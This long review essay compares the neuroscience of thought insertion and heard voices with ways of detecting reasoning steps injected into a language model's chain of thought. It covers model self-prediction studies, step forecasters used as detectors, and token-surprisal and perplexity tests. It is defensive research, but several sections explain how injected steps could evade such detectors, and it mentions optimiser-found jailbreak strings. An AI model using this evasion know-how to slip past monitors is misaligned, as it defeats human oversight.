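Many thoughts come as inner speech, the silent production of words in the mind. If inserted thoughts are inner speech, the comparator can use the command to produce certain words and a prediction of how they will sound. *A primer on corollary discharges* (2026) notes that a signal from the motor cortex precedes inner speech, much as one precedes speech aloud. This is an independent reason to treat inner speech as a form of action. The brain may check inner speech because inner speech uses the same machinery as speech aloud, which would answer Gallagher's question about why the check exists.

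Langland-Hassan (2008) develops this reply by placing inserted thoughts and voices on a single spectrum. When the brain fails to filter its own inner speech, patients may describe the more vivid episodes as voices and the fainter ones as inserted thoughts. Junginger and Frame had asked 26 patients to rate their voices from 1 (entirely inside the head) to 10 (clearly outside it). Eleven gave ratings of 5 or below, so hearing a "voice" is often not much like hearing someone speak.

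Vicente argues that this reply can explain voices or inserted thoughts, but not both. If inner speech is normally faint because the brain has predicted it, then it should become vivid and sound like a voice when the prediction fails, which leaves silent inserted thoughts unexplained. If inner speech is instead faint because it is only simulated speech, a failed prediction could make it seem foreign without making it louder, but the theory no longer explains why voices sound like voices. The argument assumes that the two symptoms are distinct, as many patients say they are. Langland-Hassan avoids the dilemma by placing both symptoms on a single spectrum, but still has to explain why a failure of filtering would leave some episodes so faint.

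Interviews by Langdon and colleagues also count against a simple link between inner speech and voices. The researchers found no correlation between patients' voices and their ordinary inner speech in speed, volume or use of "you" and "he", although the two should be similar if voices are misattributed inner speech. Patients also reported answering their voices in inner speech, and they recognised the answers as their own. A general failure to monitor inner speech should have affected the answers as well as the voices.

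Swiney and Sousa (2014), in *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations*, identify a problem in the model itself. When people speak aloud, the brain can compare the sound it predicted with the sound they hear. Inner speech makes no sound. Swiney and Sousa propose that it is the prediction itself, made conscious while the brain holds back the command to the mouth. Comparing inner speech with the prediction would then mean comparing the prediction with itself, which would always produce a match.

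They suggest that the brain compares the prediction with the intention instead. If the forward model were faulty, a person would intend to say one thing, produce inner speech with a different meaning, and notice the mismatch. This could explain why voices differ from a patient's ordinary inner speech. The account also depends on intentions again, though an intention to say something is less mysterious than an intention to have a thought.

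### Imagined and heard syllables

Inner speech makes no sound, so experimenters cannot measure directly whether the brain dampens it. In *Neurophysiological evidence of efference copies to inner speech*, Whitford, Jack and colleagues (2017) measured how inner speech changes the brain's response to a real sound. Participants watched a line move across a screen towards a fixed line. At the moment the lines met, participants silently produced "ba" or "bi", and their headphones played a recording of a man saying one of the two. The recorded syllable had an even chance of matching the imagined one. In other blocks, participants only listened.

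The researchers recorded the N1, an electrical brain response that peaks about a tenth of a second after a sound begins and is larger for louder sounds. Among 42 participants, the N1 was smaller when the imagined and heard syllables matched than when participants only listened, by 0.43 standard deviations of the differences between conditions. When the syllables did not match, the N1 was about the same as during listening alone, so the brain had apparently predicted a particular syllable. In a further experiment, the effect disappeared when the sound came a few hundred milliseconds before or after the imagined syllable, which shows that the prediction was also specific in time.

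*Gamma and Theta/Alpha-Band Oscillations in the Electroencephalogram* (2025) reports a near-perfect replication. But Patel suggested that the effect might instead arise because instructions to imagine "ba" lead people to expect to hear "ba", with inner speech playing no part. Whitford, Godwin and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Mechanisms Underlying the Phenomenon of Inner Speaking-Induced Suppression*, tested this by showing 70 people a syllable to remember before each sound, without asking them to imagine saying it. The N1 did not differ significantly between heard syllables that matched the one on the screen and those that did not. This makes it more likely that inner speech produces the effect, but it rules out only simple priming, because reading a syllable may create a weaker expectation than preparing to say one.

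These experiments support a specific prediction, but they do not show that the brain dampens inner speech. If Swiney and Sousa are right that inner speech is a prediction, it could dampen a matching external sound without being dampened itself. The syllable in the headphones was in a stranger's voice, but the brain partly treated it as self-produced because it matched the participant's inner speech in content and timing.

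In *Corollary Discharge Dysfunction to Inner Speech*, Whitford, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave the syllable task to 55 patients who currently heard voices, 44 patients with related diagnoses who did not, and 43 healthy people.

| Group | Effect of a matching syllable on the N1, compared with listening | Effect of a mismatching syllable, compared with listening |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Smaller, by 0.38 standard deviations | No significant difference |
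| Patients who currently heard voices | Larger, by 0.41 standard deviations | No significant difference |
| Patients who did not | No significant difference | Smaller, by 0.43 standard deviations |

The reversal in patients who heard voices fits the idea that something is wrong with how they predict inner speech, but a missing prediction wouldn't explain it. A brain that made no prediction would respond equally to matching and mismatching syllables. These patients' brains responded more strongly to a match, so the content of the inner syllable still affected how they processed the sound. Whitford and colleagues suggest that matching sounds become more noticeable to these patients rather than less, which could lead them to mistake inner speech for an outside voice.

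The third group's responses are harder to explain. The researchers had expected these patients to respond like healthy people, but they showed a different abnormality. Past voices did not account for it, because patients with and without a history of hearing voices responded similarly. The abnormality therefore seems to be associated with schizophrenia in general, and only the reversal seems to be associated with current voices. The reversal is also a group difference and may not appear in every patient. If individual differences follow a normal distribution, an average shift of 0.41 standard deviations means that about one patient in three would show no reversal.

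An older study by Ford and colleagues found that inner speech reduced the N1 in healthy people but not in patients. Swiney and Sousa object that the N1 may shrink either because the brain predicted the sound or because inner speech kept the hearing areas busy and left less capacity for the sound. The mismatch condition helps to separate these explanations, since imagining the wrong syllable should keep the hearing areas just as busy. Imagining the wrong syllable had no effect on the N1 in healthy people, which favours prediction.

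None of these experiments tested inserted thoughts. In a later chapter, Langland-Hassan notes that brain-imaging studies have linked voices to language areas, but that no such studies exist for thought insertion. Clinicians don't routinely ask whether inserted thoughts come in a particular language, which would be a simple sign that the brain's speech system had produced them. The evidence for a failed comparator is therefore strongest for voices, and it applies to inserted thoughts only if the two have a common cause.

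### Intentional binding

Researchers also study agency through people's sense of time, which doesn't require asking participants who did what. When people deliberately cause something, they tend to judge the action and its result as closer together in time than they were. This effect is called intentional binding, and the shifted key presses in the experiment Haggard describes are an example.

In *Dissecting Sense of Agency in Schizophrenia*, Rossetti, Musco and colleagues (2025) tested 30 patients and 30 healthy people. On some trials, participants pressed a switch, and a bulb lit up 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. On others, the switch moved by itself and carried the participant's finger with it. Participants estimated the delay by choosing one of five values from 50 to 850 milliseconds. The researchers subtracted the real delay from the estimate, so someone who judged a 250-millisecond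 delay to be 50 scored −200. Binding means a more negative score for deliberate presses than for passive ones. In a separate task, participants estimated the time between two flashes, to check whether they misjudged short intervals in general.

Healthy participants showed binding at the shortest delay, but patients showed none at any delay. Medication dose and length of illness did not explain the difference, and weaker attention explained only part of it. Rossetti and colleagues interpret this as a failure of motor prediction. If patients cannot rely on predictions from their own commands, they may fall back on the general expectation that a light comes on soon after a switch moves, whoever moves it.

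But patients who judged the two flashes more accurately did show binding, so part of the deficit may come from a poorer sense of time. The researchers also found no link between binding and passivity symptoms, the group that includes thought insertion. Only 6 patients had such symptoms at the time, and 9 had had them in the past, so the study could easily have missed a link. One earlier study found weaker binding in patients with delusions of control, but another found stronger binding in patients with passivity symptoms, though its healthy participants did not show the usual effect.

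Binding may not be specific to one's own actions. Frith's review describes an experiment in which binding was just as strong when people watched someone else press the button as when they pressed it themselves, but disappeared when a machine pressed it. If so, binding reflects the perception that some agent caused an event, but not who the agent was, which is the main question in thought insertion.

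### A prediction that is also the command

*An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (Lukitsch, 2025) defends a single account of agency for thought and movement. In the traditional model, one system issues commands and another predicts their results. Lukitsch instead uses predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and works to reduce the errors. Here a prediction also serves as the command. For example, the brain predicts that the arm will rise, and the muscles make the prediction come true. The feeling of agency comes from reducing the errors during this process.

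Lukitsch uses this to answer the regress objection. A person starts with a vague prediction of where a thought is heading, which gradually sharpens into the thought itself, so there is no earlier, complete thought that would need another one before it. An unbidden thought causes a prediction error at first, but the person's later predictions account for it, and it feels like their own. A thought seems foreign only if the error persists. Since prediction happens throughout the brain rather than in one special module, it can go wrong for some thoughts and not for others.

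Lukitsch presents this theory as a conceptual possibility, not an empirical finding. The theory answers the regress objection well, since people often start a sentence without knowing how it will end. Its answer to the objection about unbidden thoughts is less convincing. Obsessive thoughts return for years against a person's will and still don't seem foreign, so the theory must explain why their prediction errors fade while those of inserted thoughts persist. Without an independent way to measure the error, the theory could explain either outcome after the fact. Carruthers made the same complaint about cue weighting.

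The proposal would also make a poor defence against injected reasoning. In Lukitsch's version, a thought feels like one's own if later thinking can incorporate it, and a language model would soon incorporate a plausible injected step.

### Beliefs about where a thought came from

Context can also weaken people's sense that a thought is theirs. In *Simulated thought insertion*, Olson, Landry and colleagues (2016) told 60 people that a fake brain scanner could read and influence their thoughts. Participants lay inside it and chose arbitrary numbers, and the experimenters used a magic trick to make the machine appear to know each choice. They presented this as mind-reading in one task and as the machine putting the number into the participant's mind in the other.

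Participants felt less control over their choices in the second task and took longer to make them, and a second experiment replicated this. Some described an unknown source pushing them towards particular numbers. The choices were equally free in both tasks, and nothing suggests that the cover story damaged anyone's ability to predict. Participants' beliefs about the machine were enough to change how the choice felt. Feeling less control is still much milder than being convinced that a thought belongs to somebody else, so the experiment imitates only part of the symptom.

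Langland-Hassan once defended a comparator account of thought insertion but now gives beliefs a much larger role. Langland-Hassan's later chapter treats thought insertion as a persecutory delusion, a belief that others intend to harm the patient. It quotes people in online forums who describe inserted thoughts as threats, torment or control by an enemy. On this view, inserted thoughts need not share any special feel. The chapter also cites a five-year study of 411 patients, in which the themes of their delusions were as likely to change as to stay the same. That would be surprising if each kind of delusion came from its own broken mechanism.

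Some evidence points the other way. In statistical studies of symptoms, thought insertion tends to occur with delusions of control and not with persecutory delusions, which is what Frith's theory would predict. Langland-Hassan attributes this to rating scales that encourage clinicians to record a report under only one heading. That may explain part of the pattern, but nobody has yet shown that it explains all of it.

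Carruthers, who defends the comparator for movement, prefers a different explanation for thought. *Delusions of Thought Insertion and the Sense of Agency*, a blog post written under the name DrNPC, describes a task in which people must complete a sentence such as "The dough was put in the hot ..." with a word that makes no sense, so they have to suppress "oven". Patients with thought insertion and some related symptoms are worse at this, which suggests they have less control over which thoughts come to mind. The post acknowledges this does not explain why they attribute the thoughts to someone else.

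### What carries over to thought

Prediction is the part of the comparator account that extends best from movement to thought, but only when the thought is in words. Inner speech has a plausible command, and the syllable experiments show that it comes with a prediction specific in content and timing. For thoughts without words, nobody has identified a command, a copy of the command or a predicted result, so the comparator account of these thoughts remains an analogy.

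The idea that a mismatch makes a thought feel foreign has less support. People often have thoughts they didn't predict and still regard them as their own, and what they believe about a machine can make an ordinary choice feel less voluntary. A mismatch may make a person wonder about a thought, but whether they disown it seems to depend on its content and where they believe it could have come from.

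A reasoning model's chain of thought is always in words, so a defence could at least compare the predicted text with the actual text. But some of the model's own steps are unlikely, like a person's unbidden thoughts, and a check that treated every surprising step as foreign would wrongly flag them as injected.

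## Models trained to predict their own behaviour

Checking a chain of thought requires a forecast to compare each step with. Every language model computes a distribution over the next token, which is precise but reaches only one token ahead. A model can also answer questions about itself, such as what the second word of its reply would be. These answers can reach further ahead but may not match what the model would actually do. Engineers can also train a network to forecast the content of a whole reasoning step as a set of numbers, without predicting its exact wording.

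Statistical tests of authorship rely on the next-token distribution. Whether models can make useful forecasts further ahead is a separate question, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments since 2024.

### Self-prediction against an outside observer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, gave models a prompt and asked them to predict, without any chain of thought, a property of the reply they would write. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its reply, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers then ran the model on the prompt to check the prediction.

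Before training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on sets of prompts left out of that training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Another model trained on the same examples might learn the same patterns, so the researchers also trained a second model on the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts itself better, it may have privileged access, meaning knowledge of itself that an equally able outside observer lacks. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%, so the advantage did not come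 from one model being better at prediction in general. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

The forecasts also changed when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new questions about itself. This changed how it replied to other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The model was therefore not just repeating facts about itself from the earlier training.

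The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its completion of "Near the summits of Mount" might work out "Fuji" in its earlier layers and extract the "u" in later ones. This would explain why the method failed on longer outputs, since a network can work out a word in one pass but probably not a whole review. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in their story or the length of their reply.

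Self-prediction also gave no advantage on a question about yielding to pressure. Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?", while GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting whether Llama would.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that a model could simulate its own processing in this way without monitoring it. That would be privileged access but not introspection in the strong sense. For a defence, this objection matters less than the simulation's short range, because a comparator needs only an accurate forecast. Simulating the next word adds little to the distribution the network already computes, and reasoning steps are usually much longer than a word.

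### Similarity between predictor and target

GPT-4o may have predicted Llama poorly because the two models differ in training data and behaviour. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested this explanation on 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random seed used in training.

The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in the sentences' log probabilities under the model, log P(S₁) − log P(S₂). For the other, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. If a model has privileged access, its answers should track its own probabilities more closely than they track a near twin's.

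The models' answers tracked the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But after the researchers accounted for similarity, a model had no advantage in predicting itself. Even the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25 on the grammar questions. A second experiment, in which models judged which of two words better continued a text, also found no advantage in self-prediction.

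This doesn't refute *Looking Inward*, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves, and the models in the earlier study also did poorly before training. A better test would repeat the training with a nearly identical model as the outside observer. Both models would learn from the same record of the target's behaviour, then be tested on prompts where they behave differently. If the target still predicted itself better than the models' similarity could explain, that would support privileged access. If the observer did as well as its similarity to the target suggested, the original advantage probably came from similarity.

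In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what kinds of text activate particular features inside Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 8B itself scored 76.2 out of 100, slightly below two close relatives, the older Llama 3 8B (77.0) and a chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B (77.1). The unrelated Qwen3 8B scored 70.3. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, but rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping between its internal representations and those of Llama 3.1 8B. They interpret the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own internals, though close relatives of Llama 3.1 8B seem to share much of its access.

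*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its answer helps predict its other answers better than an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer. But the other models came from outside the model's family, so here too, their differences from the model being predicted could account for at least part of the advantage.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes a middle position, attributing the advantage to a model's access to its own learned concepts but arguing that the experiments don't show that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

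A defence may benefit if a copy of the model can forecast the model's behaviour as well as the model itself can. An operator could then use a separate copy as the forecaster and keep suspect text away from it. But an attacker who downloads an open-weight model could also forecast its reasoning steps and write insertions to match them.

Some facts about a model's operation may be inaccessible to any forecaster of this kind. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) asked models to write a sentence and then classify their sampling temperature as high or low. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, models nearly always answered "high", whatever the actual setting. They were also no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's. The sampler is outside the network, so a model can usually only infer the temperature from the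 text.

### Predicting a word and a conclusion

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction without training models for it. In one task, a model reads a question and names the *k*-th word of the answer it would give. It then answers normally at temperature 0, and the prediction counts as correct only if the word matches exactly. Llama 3.3 70B did best, at 60.4%. GPT-4o scored 55.8%, and Hermes 4 405B came last, at 38.2%.

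These scores are high for an exact match, but it is unclear how far ahead the models were predicting, because the paper's main text gives *k* as 1 to 10 and its appendix gives 1 to 3. Predicting the first word is close to ordinary next-token prediction, so an average over the first three words would show much less foresight than an average over ten.

In another task, a model predicts the conclusion its chain of thought will reach. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 ethical dilemmas with two options each and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They ran each tested model ten times with a chain of thought and averaged the probabilities it gave each option. They also asked it to predict those probabilities without reasoning first. For comparison, they collected its immediate answer to each dilemma.

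The researchers measured how far each quick answer was from the reasoned one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over the options of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the reasoned probability and *q* the quick one. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives option A a probability of 0.9 after reasoning, 0.8 in its forecast and 0.5 in its immediate answer. The divergence is about 0.037 nats for the forecast and 0.368 for the immediate answer. GPT 5.2's forecasts were on average much closer to its reasoned answers than its immediate answers were. On the benchmark's percentage scale for this task, models scored from 54% (Hermes 4 405B) to 70% (Llama 3.3 70B).

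Across the benchmark, models also predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity. Another possible explanation for the result on conclusions is that asking a model to predict a later, reasoned answer makes it consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3 32B, the forecasting prompt spread the model's attention more widely over the text, and imposing this attention pattern on the immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the shift towards the forecast. The researchers suggest that wider attention leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the forecast may be a better quick answer rather than a preview of the chain of thought.

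Asking a model the same question about other AI systems can help to separate these explanations. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used this control on nine evaluations of behaviour, including how often a model gives up a correct answer under pressure. Models saw the exact test questions and forecast how often they would behave in a given way. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.24 with their actual behaviour. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than either, with a correlation of 0.35. The pattern was the same for newer and larger models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of what looked like self-knowledge was therefore general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

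The same study repeated the training from *Looking Inward* on four newer models and found large gains in predicting properties of a single reply:

| Model | Before training | After training | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% | 73.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% | 70.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% | 64.7% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% | 71.4% | 38.4% |

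The training barely improved the models' forecasts of their general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a network already represents its next reply while it processes a prompt, so training only has to connect that representation to the question. But a single pass may not represent a tendency across many situations. Much of a reasoning step may also be absent, because the model works it out over many tokens.

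When the researchers separately trained models to predict their own broader tendencies, they found that the training also changed those tendencies. A trained model's predictions may therefore partly describe its earlier behaviour. A comparator built into a reasoning model would have the same problem, since each update to the forecaster could alter the reasoning steps it forecasts. Engineers could repeat the training until the forecasts match the steps, or put the forecaster in a separate network.

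### Forecasting the content of the next step

Two systems from late 2026 forecast reasoning steps without putting the forecast into words. Both use a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which trains a network to predict an encoded version of something it has not seen. The encoding can leave out incidental details. *Latent-JEPA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a glass tip off a table and can expect it to break without predicting where each piece will land.

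*StepJEPA* (Elshabrawy, Utiyama and Aji, 2026) trains a single small transformer to encode and forecast the steps of a solution. During training, the encoder compresses each written step, typically 15 to 40 tokens, into a block of two or three vectors. The predictor reads the problem and the earlier blocks and forecasts the next block. Training reduces the average squared difference between the forecast and the encoding of the actual step.

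When the trained model solves a new problem, it feeds each forecast back in to produce the next and determines when to stop. The forecasts replace the written chain of thought, and the model writes only the answer. On a set of school mathematics problems, a version with 124 million parameters answered 45.0% correctly and wrote an average of 2.2 tokens per problem. The same base model with a written chain of thought answered 43.1% correctly and wrote an average of 31.3 tokens.

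The forecasts contribute to these results. When Elshabrawy and colleagues removed the part of the training that rewards accurate forecasts, accuracy on arithmetic problems longer than any in training fell from 60.2% to 27.0%. Shuffling or erasing the forecast blocks also reduced accuracy to chance or nearly zero on the benchmarks they checked.

Latent-JEPA applies a similar idea to chemistry, using a model with 8 billion parameters. The model first produces several internal vectors, or "thoughts", and then writes the rest of its solution. During training, the last of these vectors is trained to predict encodings of the remaining steps, the answer and, where there is one, the resulting molecule. This improved the model's average results on all six measures of molecular optimisation, but results on molecule editing were mixed. Zhao and colleagues use the predictions only during training, although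 they note that similar systems could also use them afterwards.

### Turning a step predictor into a detector

Both systems were designed for better or faster reasoning, and neither checks who wrote a step. StepJEPA doesn't normally write out its steps, so a detector would have to run StepJEPA's encoder on each written step as it arrived and measure the distance from the forecast. To act as a detector, Latent-JEPA would have to keep its predictors running after training and encode the text that actually followed.

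The training data would also have to change. Both systems learn from reference solutions, so they predict what would come next in a good solution. A detector has to predict what a particular model would write, including its habits and mistakes, so it should learn from that model's own chains of thought. Otherwise it would accept any competent step, whoever wrote it, and reject unusual steps that the model wrote itself.

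The detector would then need a distance threshold that keeps false alarms rare over a long chain. Setting it would require measuring distances for both genuine and foreign steps. Encodings may also all point in much the same direction, which would make the distances between unrelated steps misleadingly small. Zhao and colleagues subtract the average encoding to make the differences clearer.

A single forecast also works badly when several next steps are valid. Elshabrawy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can average over them. Suppose two equally likely steps have encodings of equal length at right angles to each other. The best single forecast of that length points halfway between them, 45 degrees from each. Both genuine steps would then look wrong, while an injected step encoded at the halfway point would match perfectly. To avoid this, a detector would need to forecast several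 possible steps, with a probability for each.

Like next-token predictions, StepJEPA's forecasts would adapt to any injected step that the detector accepted. Forecasting several steps ahead, as in Latent-JEPA, could help because some forecasts would have been made before the insertion. Forecasts that far ahead would probably be less precise, however.

A model's existing ability to distinguish its own text could not replace these additions. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li et al., 2026) put the same text in an assistant, user or system message and found that 13 of 25 open models represented the assistant version distinctly. Seven of the 25 could also identify which messages were theirs. All these tests counted text in the assistant's role as the model's own, whoever had written it, and prefilled reasoning is also labelled as the assistant's.

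### Predictable steps and useful steps

Better forecasts would make a detector more sensitive, but they also run into a limit, because a step that the forecaster can fully predict adds little to the reasoning. Information theory expresses this as a bound. Let *C* be the text so far, *S* the next step and *A* the answer. The amount that *S* reveals about *A*, on average, cannot exceed the uncertainty about *S* beforehand:

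I(*A*; *S* | *C*) ≤ H(*S* | *C*)

If a step has two equally likely versions, its entropy is 0.693 nats, and it can reduce uncertainty about the answer by at most that amount on average. The limit falls to 0.056 nats if one version has a probability of 0.99, and to zero if the step is known in advance.

This bound does not account for the computation needed to produce a step. At temperature 0, the prompt determines the whole chain of thought, so in principle none of it is uncertain. Writing it out still helps because the network can do only a limited amount of computation per token, and it can build on each written result. A forecaster that could supply the same result before the model wrote it would already have done that computation. StepJEPA uses such forecasts in place of the written steps, which leaves a detector with no written step to check.

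Suppose a model is multiplying 47 by 86 and has written that 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282. A forecaster can easily predict that the next step will add these numbers, but an injected step that gives the total as 4,142 instead of 4,042 would still match that forecast. To catch the error, the forecaster must predict the total, which means doing the addition itself. It would then be checking whether the step is correct rather than who wrote it, so it would flag the model's own mistakes and miss correct injected steps.

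Forecasts are likely to be most useful for routine steps, such as copying a number from an earlier line or restating the question. The model rarely varies these steps, so a mismatch is strong evidence of interference. They are also worth checking because a changed digit can make the answer wrong. When the model chooses a method or introduces a new idea, a detector can realistically forecast only a range of acceptable steps. An intruder would therefore do best to insert a false step where the model's reasoning is hardest to predict.

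## Testing authorship from token probabilities and sampling records

Anyone who can run a language model can feed a finished chain of thought back through it, look up the probability of each token, and check whether the text is more surprising than the model's own writing should be. A program can do this without relying on the model's answers, so the test works whether or not the network represents the surprise internally. If the operator recorded the sampler's random numbers, which the network never receives, the program can also make up for the missing efference copy by redoing each draw.

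### Surprisal minus entropy

For tokens that the model sampled, surprisal minus entropy averages zero, because entropy is the expected surprisal. This holds at every position, whatever text came before, so the differences still average zero when a program adds them up over a step. Dividing the sum by its standard deviation gives a score:

*z* = Σ(*s*ₜ − *H*ₜ) ÷ √(Σ*σ*ₜ²)

Here *s*ₜ is the surprisal of token *t*, *H*ₜ is the entropy at its position, and *σ*ₜ is the standard deviation of the surprisal there. The model's own steps should score around 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.

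If the text comes from a source with a different distribution, *q*, and the model's distribution is *p*, the expected excess per token is:

KL(*q*‖*p*) + *H*(*q*) − *H*(*p*)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. It is the extra surprisal from predicting *p* when the source follows *q*. *H*(*q*) is the source's own entropy, the surprisal that would remain even with perfect knowledge of *q*. The test subtracts *H*(*p*), the surprisal expected if the source followed *p*.

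The total can be negative, because the source may be much more predictable than the model. In the earlier example, the model follows "absolutely" with "right" nine times in ten and "wrong" one time in ten, so *H*(*p*) is 0.325 nats. An intruder who always writes "wrong" has zero entropy and a divergence of 2.303, which gives an excess of 1.978. An intruder who always writes "right" has a divergence of 0.105, which gives an excess of −0.220. That intruder's text is less surprising than the model's own, so a test that checks only for excess surprisal will pass it. Stock phrases and other very predictable text can have the same effect.

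### How long a step has to be

Suppose, for illustration, that injected text has an average excess of 0.3 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, and that the detector raises an alarm at a score of 3. Over *n* tokens, the excess adds up to 0.3*n* while the standard deviation grows to √*n*, so the average score is 0.3√*n*. The detector catches half of injected 100-token steps, which score 3 on average, but about 7% of 25-token steps, which score 1.5 on average.

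A clean step has a 0.135% chance of scoring above 3, which seems low. But a chain of thought with 200 clean steps has 200 chances to raise a false alarm, and 1 − (1 − 0.00135)²⁰⁰ is about 0.24. So about 24% of clean chains would raise an alarm. To reduce that to 1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 3.89 and miss more injections:

| Length of injected step | Average score | Caught at a threshold of 3 | Caught at a threshold of 3.89 |
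|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 1.5 | 7% | 1% |
| 100 tokens | 3.0 | 50% | 19% |
| 225 tokens | 4.5 | 93% | 73% |
| 400 tokens | 6.0 | 99.9% | 98% |

At 15 to 40 tokens, the typical length of a step in StepJEPA's training data, even the lower threshold would catch only 3% to 14% of injections.

These percentages assume that the differences at separate positions are independent and that the scores are normally distributed. Independence can fail in the model's own text because each token depends on the ones before it, but the differences are still uncorrelated, so the formula gives the right standard deviation.

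Normality is a worse approximation, because surprisal cannot fall below zero but has no fixed upper limit. In a 30-token step where every position is like the one after "absolutely", the model would write "wrong" three times on average, and eight or more times would push the score above 3. This happens in about 0.8% of steps, nearly six times as often as it would under a normal distribution. About four in five clean chains of 200 such steps would raise an alarm.

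Independence matters more with injected text because the model's predictions adapt to the inserted words, so most of the excess may come near the beginning. If all the excess in a 100-token step fell in its first 25 tokens, the average score would be 0.75 instead of 3, and the detector would catch it about 1% of the time. Scoring shorter stretches would help but would also create more opportunities for false alarms.

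The program must also use the sampler's distribution after temperature and any other adjustments. A common adjustment, top-p, removes the least likely tokens. On its recent models, Anthropic accepts only the default value of 0.99, which keeps the most likely tokens that together make up 99% of the probability. The sampler cannot draw a token outside that group, so finding one in the text is close to proof of tampering, though an intruder can avoid leaving such tokens by choosing plausible words.

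### When injections are rare

The share of alarms that are real depends on how often intruders inject steps. A hypothetical set of 100,000 chains has 200 clean steps in each, and 100 of the chains also contain an injected step of 100 tokens. At a threshold of 3, about 23,650 of the untouched chains and about 62 of the chains with an injection would raise an alarm. Only about one alarm in 380 would come from a chain with an injected step.

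At the higher threshold, about 1,000 untouched chains and 20 altered ones would raise an alarm. About one alarm in 50 would come from an altered chain, and four in five injections would raise no alarm.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the operator only has the model redo the suspicious step, false alarms use some extra computation. If a person has to investigate, or the system stops work, 23,650 false alarms would make the check useless.

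### The same score on human and machine text

Researchers have tried this score mainly on a different problem, distinguishing machine-written passages from human ones. The earlier detector DetectGPT made about a hundred slightly altered versions of each passage and checked whether the model assigned them lower probability than the original. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the alterations with a calculation at each token. It adds a passage's log probability to its total entropy and divides the sum by the standard deviation, which gives *z* with the sign reversed. This took 233 seconds on one set of passages from five models, compared with about 22 hours for DetectGPT.

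The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.989 when each of the five models scored its own text. Log probability alone reached 0.868. Entropy alone reached 0.505, barely above chance, but subtracting it removes differences in how predictable each passage was to begin with.

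Later work still uses the method. *Glimpse* (2024) estimates the distributions of closed models so that outsiders can calculate the score for them too, and *FIBER* (2026) uses the score as the main signal in a newer detector.

These results are less encouraging for a defence against injected reasoning. Machine passages typically scored about 3 and human passages close to 0. But if a model samples directly from the distribution that later scores the text, its own passages should average about 0. Bao and colleagues attribute the gap to machines' tendency to choose probable words. Training alone cannot make a model's output more probable than expected under its own distribution, so the samplers probably favoured likely tokens, for instance by leaving out unlikely ones. Otherwise, human and machine text might have scored similarly. An operator should therefore measure how the model's own chains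 score under its usual settings rather than assume they average 0.

The score also worked when a different model calculated it. When Neo-2.7 scored text from four other models, AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98. This is useful for catching machine-written essays, but it means that text from one model also tends to score as machine-written when another model evaluates it. A reasoning step from a different model may therefore be much harder to detect than one from a person.

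### Perplexity filters

A simpler test uses surprisal without the entropy. It usually measures perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal in nats. Perplexity filters became a standard proposal in 2023, after researchers found that an optimiser could find strings of tokens that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. The strings looked like gibberish, so their perplexity under a language model was very high.

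*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested two filters. One used the perplexity of the whole prompt, and the other used the highest perplexity in any window of ten tokens. Both caught every string that the optimiser produced. Neither flagged the harmful requests without those strings, because the researchers had set the thresholds at the highest values found among those requests. On a separate set of ordinary prompts, the filters flagged about one in ten.

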